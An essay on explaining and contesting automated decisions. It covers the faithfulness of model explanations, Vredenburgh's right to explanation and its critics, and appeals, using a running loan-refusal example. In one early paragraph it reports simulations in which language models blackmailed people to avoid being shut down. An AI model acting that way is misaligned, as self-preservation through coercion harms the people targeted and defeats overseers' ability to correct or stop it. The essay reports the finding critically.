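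The experiment did not directly test whether the stated reasons had produced the choices, and larger models may behave differently. But it gives a bank good grounds for caution, because an operator could change the reasons customers receive by editing a few lines of instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that stated reasons are useful to auditors even if the model produces them after the fact, because a forum judges the account it receives and not the hidden process behind it. This seems too generous. A forum in Bovens's sense can also ask whether the account is adequate, and a false account of why a bank refused a loan is inadequate. The bank could check the account by testing its counterfactual faithfulness. If a language model refused a loan applicant and gave her debt ratio as the decisive reason, an employee could change the ratio to 20% and run the case again, preferably several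 times, since such models can give different answers to the same question. If the model still refused her, the stated reason would be wrong or at least incomplete.

An accurate explanation of a model's output doesn't necessarily justify the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe 2025 simulations by Lynch and other researchers in which models with ordinary business goals used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In their written reasoning, the models acknowledged that blackmail was unethical but treated it as necessary. That reasoning may well have accurately reflected why they acted, but it didn't justify what they did.

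### Simpler models and human reasons

Some critics of post-hoc explanation prefer models that people can understand from the start. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and recommend interpretable models where they are suitable. They admit that such models may be less accurate, in medicine for example, and think that policymakers should face that trade-off openly.

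An interpretable model solves the problem of faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation. The formula in the loan case is about as interpretable as a model can be. The applicant could calculate her own score, see the effect of every input and tell if the bank gave her a misleading selection of reasons. She still couldn't tell from the formula whether the debt ratio deserved a weight of 3.

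Simple models are also not always an option. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a decision tree, a simple series of yes-or-no questions, cannot replace a language model when the task involves reading letters and other documents. Leonelli instead proposes that experts first draw up a network of the relevant facts and the probabilities that connect them. For a welfare benefit, the facts would include employment, income, residence and past contributions. A language model would extract the facts from the applicant's documents, and the network would produce the conclusion and a record of each step. If the facts contradicted one another, the system would have the language model check the documents again.

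Leonelli's proposal would bring explanation closer to justification, because identifiable people would have to choose the assumptions in advance and could later have to defend them. The consistency check might catch the loan applicant's false debt ratio if her file also contained her actual debts and income. But the proposal is an untested design. It leaves hard problems open, including how to translate ordinary language reliably into the network's categories, and experts can still write down bad assumptions.

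Another reply is that people's accounts of their decisions are no more reliable than explanations of a model's output. A loan officer may sincerely blame an applicant's debts when the real cause was her accent. A tester can change one input to a model, keep the rest the same, and rerun it in seconds, but nobody can rerun the officer's decision with only the accent changed. The explanation of the model's output may well be a more trustworthy account of what caused the decision. This is one reason critics suspect a double standard when people demand more from models than from officials.

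Models compare less favourably with the officer at justifying a decision. The officer may be wrong about her own motives and still give good reasons for the refusal, which her manager can check against the file. If she learns that the true debt ratio is 20%, she can also conclude that the bank should reverse its decision. If someone enters 20% into the model, it returns a score of 635, and a person at the bank still has to decide whether to reopen the case.

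## The moral argument for a right to explanation and its critics

Philosophers have asked whether institutions would morally owe people explanations even if no law required them. The laws on explanation don't prove that they would, because legislators sometimes create rights whose burdens outweigh their benefits. Much of the debate concerns Kate Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022).

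Vredenburgh opens with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and then killed a year later without learning the charge or the rules of the procedure. Something similar happened on a smaller scale to teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

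### Informed self-advocacy

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest, must be necessary for protecting it, and must not cost too much. Applied to explanation, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.
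2. Opaque models and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, because they do so better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanation against these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to influence the rules (for example, by commenting on a regulation before an agency adopts it), plan around existing rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability. The loan applicant kept her debts low and was refused anyway, and it makes little sense to work towards something for years if a mistake can ruin the plan and nobody will correct it.

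The argument applies to hierarchies because the people at the top make rules for everyone else, and knowledge of how the rules work is scattered among many employees. Because hierarchies are also very useful, Vredenburgh thinks only those that people can't avoid owe explanations. These include private companies that distribute goods essential to a fair chance in life. Although nobody forces the loan applicant to borrow, they have little free choice in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home.

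### Kyle Behm's rejections

The claim that people need explanations, rather than just some other kind of information, is harder to defend. Vredenburgh tests it on a real case. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour at work since then. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American employment discrimination law, that the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

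Nobody ever explained the rejections to Behm, but one piece of evidence from a friend was enough to start a complaint. A critic might conclude that people only need evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained, because laypeople who learn that something counted against them often can't tell that it shouldn't have. For example, a woman who loses a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that its value as a sign is doubtful. If the employer had to state its reason for using the score, she would have something to dispute.

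Besides information, Behm had a lawyer in the family and an agency that could receive the complaint. The imagined Kyles would learn more from an employer's reasons than from the word "red", but they would still need someone to help them and somewhere to take a complaint. Vredenburgh cautions that discrimination may be a special case in the labour market, so the example doesn't establish that employers owe an explanation to everyone they turn down.

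### What institutions would have to provide

To be useful, an explanation must be true and the person must be able to understand it. Vredenburgh considers the objection that these requirements conflict. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one helps only experts and people who can afford to hire them. A company could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but then it would have to gather extensive data about everyone and document every small step of its decisions.

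Vredenburgh's solution is to ask less of the company's explanation and to give people someone to help them use it. The company would have to describe its rules at a high level, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally brings about the results the rules reward. A lender could explain that it lowers the scores of people with high debt ratios because they default more often, and that paying off existing debts usually makes people better able to repay new ones. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this encourages people to become better borrowers instead of improving whichever number the model uses.

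The helpers would be experts available free of charge, like caseworkers in the welfare system. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions in a pilot programme, people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate". Before, they could call a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. Experts who see many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as many applicants in Kyle Behm's position.

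Vredenburgh argues that all this is affordable because many laws already require reasons and computer scientists have developed cheap methods for explaining models. This is good evidence about the cost of the explanations, but it reveals little about the cost of the experts. The paper gives no estimate for them, and a country would need a great many to help everyone whom a bank, an employer or an agency turns down.

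High-level rules may also be too general for the loan applicant, since the rule about debt ratios is sensible and the error is in her file. Vredenburgh argues that general information is often enough, citing an algorithm the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work were wrongly sent debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases. But the Australian rule itself was wrong, and anyone with irregular work could see that it didn't fit them. The loan applicant would find nothing wrong with the rule, so she needs to know that the bureau applied it to a ratio of 40%. Vredenburgh does want explanations to show that a rule was applied appropriately, and the applicant's explanation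 would have to include that figure to do so.

### Other foundations for the right

Several philosophers agree that institutions owe explanations but doubt that self-advocacy is a sufficient reason. Seth Lazar starts from political power. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, an announcement from his research group, MINT, people in general must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, which opaque systems may make impossible. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adds that on Lazar's view the people who authorise a power must be able to determine that others are using it legitimately. In a democracy those people are the citizens. Institutions would therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person they refused, even if nobody had complained. This argument fits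 a tax office, or a credit bureau that scores nearly every adult in a country, better than a small local bank, which has little governing power.

Reuben Binns appeals to public reason, the idea that institutions must justify their rules by principles that citizens share. As Huang and Grote describe it, a justification fails if it depends on claims that some citizens could reasonably reject. A welfare agency could not cite a religious doctrine about marriage to defend a model that favours married applicants, however clearly it explained the model. Binns's approach therefore requires institutions to give reasons and restricts which reasons count.

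Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. These duties concern what decision-makers know and what they do, and using an automated system sometimes violates them. This seems to place the wrong earlier than Vredenburgh does. A bank that refused the loan applicant without finding out whether the 40% was correct may have failed to consider her properly. If so, it wronged her before she asked for an explanation, and a good explanation would not undo that wrong.

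Samuel Dishaw published "The Right to a Justification" in *Political Philosophy* in 2025. Huang and Grote group Dishaw with Grant and colleagues, as philosophers who think the right needs a more basic foundation than self-advocacy. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly want algorithms to help people understand why a decision is correct, and argue that this serves fairness, trust and contestability better than transparency does. These views differ less from Vredenburgh's than the titles suggest, because the explanations Vredenburgh wants for accountability already include the reasons in favour of a rule.

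In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz made a more damaging criticism in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation can support self-advocacy only if it is reliable and someone can check it independently. In some areas, decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go along, so they can't write down the criteria in advance. An experienced editor choosing a first novel might be an example. Cordasco and Véliz think that requiring detailed, checkable explanations in such areas would systematically make decisions worse, whether people or machines make them. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, and that institutions that do owe detailed explanations owe them on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. The loan applicant would probably keep her claim on those grounds, since fairness requires a lender to use her real debts.

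People may also have reason to want an explanation even when they can't use it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues observe that a supreme court gives reasons even though nobody can appeal its judgments, and that giving them treats the losing side as people who can think and criticise. They doubt that a machine-generated explanation can show the same respect, because no human decision-maker has had to find the reasons.

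### Whether companies can give the right kind of explanation

Taylor attacks the assumption that institutions can supply what the moral argument calls for. An explanation should identify what made the difference to a decision, in as much detail as the person needs. Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant lacks a long borrowing history. That may be all she needs to know to improve her chances next time. To judge whether the decision was fair, she also needs to know why borrowing history matters. It might indicate responsible use of credit, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth. Taylor thinks that people often need this second kind of explanation, which gives the reason a factor matters.

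This leads to two problems. Some models are so complex that we may not be able to find out what made the difference. Models also have no reasons, so in Taylor's view asking a model for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you.

Complexity makes some decisions much harder to explain than others. Huang and Grote cite research arguing that, under certain conditions, counterfactual explanations do capture what made the difference. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) also argues that an algorithm's complexity doesn't automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. In the loan case, replacing 40% with 20% is enough to show what made the difference. Difference makers are harder to find in a model that uses thousands of closely related inputs, and Taylor treats how often anyone can find them as an open empirical question.

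The missing reasons are less of a problem, because Vredenburgh demands them from institutions, not from models. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. But a right to explanation exists partly to end such secrecy, so the secrecy doesn't show that the right is impossible to honour. At most it shows that companies would have to change a great deal, which is Taylor's third objection. Honouring the right would mean examining banks, hospitals and government offices far more closely than anyone ever examined bank managers. Taylor doesn't consider this objection decisive but thinks the case for the right must be very strong to justify such scrutiny. For lending, the change is less radical than it sounds, since for about fifty years American lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

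### Whether people need explanations at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation* and deny that the right exists in most cases. They consider a right to have a particular decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They allow that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

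The loan case partly supports them, since the applicant would have seen the 40% in a copy of her file. But a credit file may contain dozens of entries, and she would first have to suspect that one of them was wrong. An explanation would show her which entry mattered.

A right also may not need to be useful often. Most criminal defendants may be guilty, yet all of them have a right to a fair trial, because the alternative is terrible for the few who are innocent. A mistaken loan refusal is much less serious than a wrongful conviction, so the comparison doesn't prove that there is a right to explanation. Still, Karlan and Kugelberg can't rely only on the claim that explanations are rarely useful. They would also have to show that what the few stand to lose is too small to justify the burden on everyone else.

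Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. People who know that could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would have no use for machine learning. Robbins concludes that any decision requiring an explanation, such as a loan refusal, should be left to people or to ordinary programs. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers that people can often judge what they can't turn into rules. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well, and why, but couldn't write a program that drives. Similarly, the loan applicant can see that a decision based on a false debt ratio is wrong without knowing how to build a scoring model.

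### Laypeople, experts and certificates

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo doubt that ordinary people can use the explanations they would receive. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo hold that interpreting an explanation of a model correctly takes both statistical knowledge and knowledge of the field, which laypeople usually lack. They propose that independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as regulators do for medicines. Most patients can rely on a regulator to evaluate clinical trials that they couldn't evaluate themselves.

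Grote is a co-author of both papers, and the later one is more hopeful about simple explanations. It cites psychological research finding that children develop the ability to reason about what might have happened when they are between five and twelve years old. Most adults can certainly understand a statement that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 25%. Judging whether the model should give debt ratios a weight of 3 takes much more knowledge, and for that task an independent body would serve the public better than thousands of letters to individual borrowers.

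Certification and explanation catch different errors. A certificate for the vendor's model would not have revealed the false debt ratio, which the applicant is best placed to recognise. Huang and Grote also object that certification, like other proposals to replace explanations, leaves the affected person with nothing to do.

### The charge of a double standard

Opponents often complain that nobody demands as much explanation from people. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that regulators may hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Alex London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that what matters is whether a treatment or an algorithm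 works. Buijsman replies that the decision to prescribe a drug needs explaining, not the drug's chemistry, and that a doctor can explain that decision, for instance by pointing to trials or to patients with similar symptoms who recovered.

The charge doesn't really apply to Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any powerful institution that people can't avoid. Kafka was writing about human officials, and an office that refuses a loan without giving reasons violates the right whether or not it used a computer to decide.

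Others openly defend a double standard. In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should be more transparent than people. Scale could be another reason to demand more transparency from algorithms. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch, who can try another bank, but a credit bureau's faulty score follows a customer to every bank that buys it. Vredenburgh makes the related point that detailed explanations of any one scoring model matter less where banks have to use several.

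### Judging systems by their results

Taylor would rather evaluate automated systems by what they do to people. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever the explanation. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented British pupils from sitting their final exams, officials calculated grades partly from how well each school was expected to perform. Pupils at weaker schools received lower grades as a result, an unfairness visible in the grades themselves, and there was a public outcry.

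Studying outcomes works well for finding patterns of error but badly for finding single mistakes. If the credit bureau's errors are rare and affect rich and poor equally, a study of outcomes might conclude that the system is excellent and miss the loan applicant's case. Taylor acknowledges that it is still unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that even philosophers who care about outcomes are wrong to look mainly at a model's accuracy, as some do, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their original answer in 72% of cases. In another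 experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of a model. Those whose model was 85% accurate did worse than those whose model was 75% accurate, apparently because they relied on the better model and put in less effort.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who would approve a model on its accuracy alone, but less of a problem for Taylor, who could measure the final decisions. They also don't show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI systems typically fall short of their goals. Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models in a supporting role, so that a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the model. For example, a loan officer might use a model to flag files for closer review, then decide from the applicant's documents.

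### What people ask for and what they get

The argument from self-advocacy assumes that people would use explanations to advocate for themselves. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) asked participants in the United States and Finland what explanations were for. Participants mentioned finding errors, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, and preparing appeals. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Another pointed out that an explanation might also show there was no reason to appeal. Some worried that people might not understand the explanations.

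Companies sometimes provide nothing that would serve these purposes. Response-ability.tech describes the experience of a man named Jani with the Finnish bank OP, which uses automated decisions as the first step in granting loans. The bank told him to call customer service for an explanation. The employee could only read him a prepared line saying that the machine makes an overall assessment using data.

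Jacob Dexe and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a larger study from 2022. Volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden used the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions to ask 26 insurance companies how they had set the volunteers' premiums. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the replies, so people who asked for meaningful information could not count on receiving it. An insurer might have argued that the right didn't cover premiums at all. The requests also predate the CJEU's 2025 ruling, so replies may have improved since then.

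People may also fail to notice that an explanation is empty. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype that recommended meals. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received sentences that looked like explanations but contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, and people might read a loan refusal more critically because it matters much more than a bad recipe. But if the effect carries over even partly, Jani's prepared line could do more harm than saying nothing, because a customer who thinks he has been given a reason may stop asking for one.

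A true but incomplete explanation can mislead. In the loan case, any one of three changes would have been enough, but rules for public benefits often require an applicant to meet every condition. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that someone who fails three conditions but hears about only one may fix it, apply again and be refused again, losing time and benefits. It recommends giving every reason, or at least mentioning that there is more than one. The study used language models in place of human readers, so it can't show how often real applicants would make this mistake.

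Vredenburgh recognises that even true, complete and easily understood explanations would be of limited use on their own, because the right to explanation belongs to a package of rights that depend on one another. If the state denies someone benefits, she needs an explanation to tell whether she should appeal, but she can't use it to overturn the denial without an appeals process.

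## Contestability: what a person needs to overturn a decision

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision already made about them and have it reviewed or revoked. The person needs both information about what may have gone wrong and a procedure, such as an appeal, in which someone must act on that information.

Huang and Grote focus on the information a person needs, which they say must give the person a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke the decision, or at least review it, correct it or run the procedure again. This information need not be an explanation. If a bank disclosed that its model was very uncertain about an applicant, she still wouldn't know why her score was low, but she would have a reason to ask for a review.

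Contesting a decision is different from justifying the use of a model, because the justification concerns everyone the model might affect. Developers and banks have to show that a model is reliable, whereas someone who contests a refusal has to find the mistake herself.

Recourse, by contrast, is a person's ability to change her situation so that a future decision goes her way. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for an internship. Such advice assumes that the decision was right, and it can be hard to follow because changing one input often changes others. With her recorded debts, the loan applicant would need an income of 62,500 euros. If she changed employers to earn more, she would lose the 15 points for her three years in the job and would then need 70,000. Recourse is the wrong remedy for her anyway, because the bank could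 advise her to bring her debt ratio down to 25% when her actual ratio has been 20% all along.

### Enough to start a review, enough to win it

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the evidence a person brings against a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They call a decision contestable when the person can meet the lower, triggering standard. What counts as enough in practice depends on the law or the customs of the field.

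The loan applicant can trigger a review by sending the bank documents that put her debt ratio at 20%. To overturn the refusal, somebody must also show that the error mattered, since the bank might have refused her at 20% too. A letter stating that she needed a ratio of 25% or less would settle this, and so would running her application again with the right figure.

The bank may not want to help a person contest its decision. Advice about recourse suits both sides, but a successful challenge exposes a mistake, and the bank could then lose its customers' trust or be held liable. Huang and Grote therefore treat contesting as adversarial and expect some organisations to hide errors.

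Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed a much wider definition in 2023, in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by ensuring that humans can intervene "as part of a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises their framework, which lists five features of contestable systems, such as built-in safeguards, and six development practices. People could use some of these to dispute a scoring model before it had scored anyone.

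Huang and Grote object that this definition covers much of what they call justification. Someone disputing her own refusal needs different information from a public deciding whether to allow a model at all. The distinction is useful, but people who want to object don't necessarily make it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023). Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision and their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI itself. An appeals desk that only accepts complaints about individual errors would reject many of these objections.

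### When the model depends on a forbidden feature

Huang and Grote examine three kinds of faulty decision to see how far counterfactual explanations help people detect them. In the first, the decision depends on a factor that the law or the institution's rules exclude, such as race. A rejected candidate may need no more evidence than the explanation "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview."

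A counterfactual could have told Kyle Behm that a better personality score would have got him the job. To overturn the decision, he would still have had to connect his low score to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had job reports to support the second point. Another candidate could receive the same counterfactual and have no such reports, so nobody can tell from the model alone which explanations a person will be able to use.

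Counterfactuals that help with recourse rarely help a person challenge a decision. Good recourse advice concerns things people can change, so developers of recourse methods try to leave out age, sex and race, which are usually the features that would reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a job candidate, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A typical method would report the extra year because it is the smallest change that would have helped him. They argue that he may challenge the decision on the ground that he would have been hired if he were white, even if race wasn't the main reason for the decision and changing it isn't the smallest change.

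Checking each forbidden feature separately isn't enough either. Suppose that a model adds 5 points for being white and 5 for being a man, and that a woman who is not white scores 612 when she needs 620. As a white woman she would score 617, and as a man who is not white she would also score 617. Only as a white man would she pass, with 622. Two separate tests would therefore find nothing, although she lost the job because of her race and sex together. If there are $n$ forbidden features with two possible values each, the number of altered versions to check is

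$$2^n - 1$$

This gives 3 versions for two features, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Features with more than two values, such as ethnicity, increase the number further.

Huang and Grote consider this exponential growth a serious drawback. It matters less to an organisation with unrestricted access to the model, because a computer can run 1,023 versions of an ordinary credit application very quickly. A rejected applicant who can get only a few answers from the model is much worse off. Sometimes nobody can run the test because the company never recorded applicants' ethnicity. The model may still track ethnicity through something like postcodes, and changing one entry in the data won't reveal that.

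### When a sound pattern doesn't fit the person

In the second kind of case, the model is accurate in general and uses only legitimate information, but it is probably wrong about this person. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan. A hospital's model predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron causes tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his body tends to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he can argue that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

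To make this argument, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia, fatigue and thalassaemia. Even then, his evidence is enough to start a review but perhaps not to overturn the prediction. Thalassaemia is itself a form of anaemia and can cause fatigue, so a doctor might conclude that the prediction of his risk was right and only the reason for it was wrong.

The explanation was useful here, because without it he wouldn't have known that his diet was the issue. But the hospital would have had to pick that counterfactual from many. To choose the most useful one on purpose, it would have to know where its model goes wrong, in which case it would presumably have fixed the problem.

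### When the record is wrong

In the third case, which is almost the same as the loan case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system wrongly shows that her ratio of debt to income is too high. The error might come from a clerical slip, a wrong formula, or old data. She could discover it if the bank told her what ratio she needed, because she can work out that hers is already lower. But errors like this are more or less random, and no method of choosing counterfactuals can guarantee that she receives the one that exposes the error.

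Of the three explanations the bank could give the loan applicant, only the one about her debt ratio would reveal the mistake. Giving her all three would solve her problem, but it would not help every applicant. Suppose another applicant has an identical file, with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt ratio of 40%, and both figures are wrong. She actually earns 50,000 euros and has a ratio of 30%. Her true score is 600 + 100 − 90 + 15 = 625, so she should get the loan. The bank tells her that a ratio of 25% would have been enough, or an income of 62,500 euros, or twelve years in the job. Each counterfactual changes only one figure, so each still relies on at least one false one. She meets none of the three conditions and concludes that the refusal was right.

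Huang and Grote recommend something much simpler for such cases: show people their records and ask whether they are correct and up to date. Either applicant would notice the false figures, and the bank could correct them and run the application again without having to explain the model. Huang and Grote say this guarantees that any error will come to light, which is too optimistic, since people skim forms and some would leave a mistake that favoured them. Still, the check takes little effort and can happen before there is a decision to contest.

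### Is explanation necessary or sufficient?

An applicant does not always need an explanation to contest a decision, because a copy of her record can be enough. If the record is correct but the model uses it wrongly, someone has to find out how the output depends on the inputs. That could be the applicant or a regulator who tests the model on her behalf.

An explanation is not enough to overturn a decision. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues point out in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that an account of how a system reached a decision doesn't show whether the system followed the relevant rules. Somebody still has to compare the account with the law, and the account may be too vague for that.

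In 2023, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. The interviews show how little an accurate explanation can offer. Each participant read a fictional letter from the city where their property was, warning them that the city had found that their home was an illegal holiday rental. The letter threatened a later penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The case came from a system that Amsterdam had designed but not yet put into use. A sheet with the letter listed what had raised the risk score, including "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

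All the participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list didn't tell them in a way they could act on. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. An owner with a licence could have sent the city a copy. An owner who had never let the home was in the hardest position, because no one can rebut a street code and it is difficult to prove that something didn't happen.

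People may also understand a refusal and still not challenge it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research with marginalised communities in India and the United States who were seeking public services. The researchers found that people needed an explanation to contest a denial, but that an explanation wasn't enough, because some were afraid to object and others had no access to legal knowledge. The explanation is necessary because an applicant who doesn't know which requirement she failed can't tell which document to bring.

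### Who reviews, by what standard and with what power

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They compare possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and whether it creates only a procedure or also establishes what the person is entitled to. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a broad, procedural provision. The Platform Work Directive sets a precise rule, the two-week limit for a reply, and also entitles workers to correction if the decision infringed their rights.

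Article 22(3) is so broad that it leaves companies to design most of the process for contesting a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that official guidance points to a review inside the company that made the decision, but doesn't specify how to conduct it. The paper quotes an earlier article in which Kaminski doubts whether a company can provide fair results when its interests differ from those of its users. Courts are more independent, but cost, delay and ignorance of their rights keep many people from using them.

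Lyons and her colleagues also studied what organisations thought a right to contest decisions would involve. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability, and 65 of the published responses discussed it or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. The respondents, mostly academics and companies, disagreed about what contestability is, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and expected it to require the same processes as contesting a human decision.

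The comparison with human decisions fails if review means asking the same decision-maker to reconsider. A loan officer might change her mind, but running a scoring model again on the same data would normally produce the same refusals.

A reviewer also needs a standard to judge the decision against. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organisations translate the applicable law into precise rules before they use a system, preferably with the regulator's approval. If someone contests a decision, an inspector checks whether the system followed those rules in that case. For this check, the organisation must have stored the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the model it used.

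Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, whose automated fares rose by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first answered complaints by saying that the algorithm had acted autonomously. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline, but did not accept that automation made any difference. The researchers suggest two rules that an inspector could have checked: cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and the price range for a class of seats must stay within 30% of its average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

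They expect the method to work best where the law is clear and depends little on facts outside the system. The loan applicant's complaint depends on such a fact, so an inspector would have to look at her documents as well as the bank's logs.

The rules themselves can also be bad. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using a French system for detecting welfare fraud as an example. The experts stressed that explanation and contestation achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are meant to protect. A reviewer who is only allowed to check whether officials followed the policy would have to uphold a decision that followed it.

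Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result, and the necessary power depends on the fault:

| Fault | Evidence that can reveal it | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a forbidden feature | Tests that change only that feature | Decide without the model, or with a corrected one |
| A pattern that doesn't fit the person | Facts about her that the model ignores | Depart from the model's output |
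| An error in the data | The record itself | Correct the record and run the case again |

A review by an impartial human can still fail the loan applicant. In one kind of appeal that Yurrita and colleagues tested, a new employee makes a fresh decision using only the information already in the application. That employee would see a debt ratio of 40% and could reasonably refuse her again. In the other kind, the customer submits objections and new information, and the original system re-evaluates the application. This would help the loan applicant, but not someone whom the system penalises because of where he was born. A bank would need to combine the two by accepting new evidence and letting a person overrule the model.

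### What people think of appeals, and who uses them

Yurrita and colleagues measured how fair people find such arrangements. Each of their 267 participants read one of 24 versions of a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases where the system had low confidence, whether and how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

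Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The chance to appeal helped about as much with an explanation as without one. Participants' judgments of the procedure predicted their overall sense of fairness better than their judgments of the information did. On this evidence, a bank that spent its whole budget on better explanations would neglect the procedure, which people care about more.

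Participants still gave negative ratings when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to submit new information and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. Participants were reacting to a short story about somebody else, and nobody in it appealed, so the ratings can't show which kind of appeal corrects more mistakes.

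Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked people about systems that might judge the participants themselves. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied the other features independently. The figures show how much each feature raised the probability that someone chose a system:

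| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections at 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to have a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
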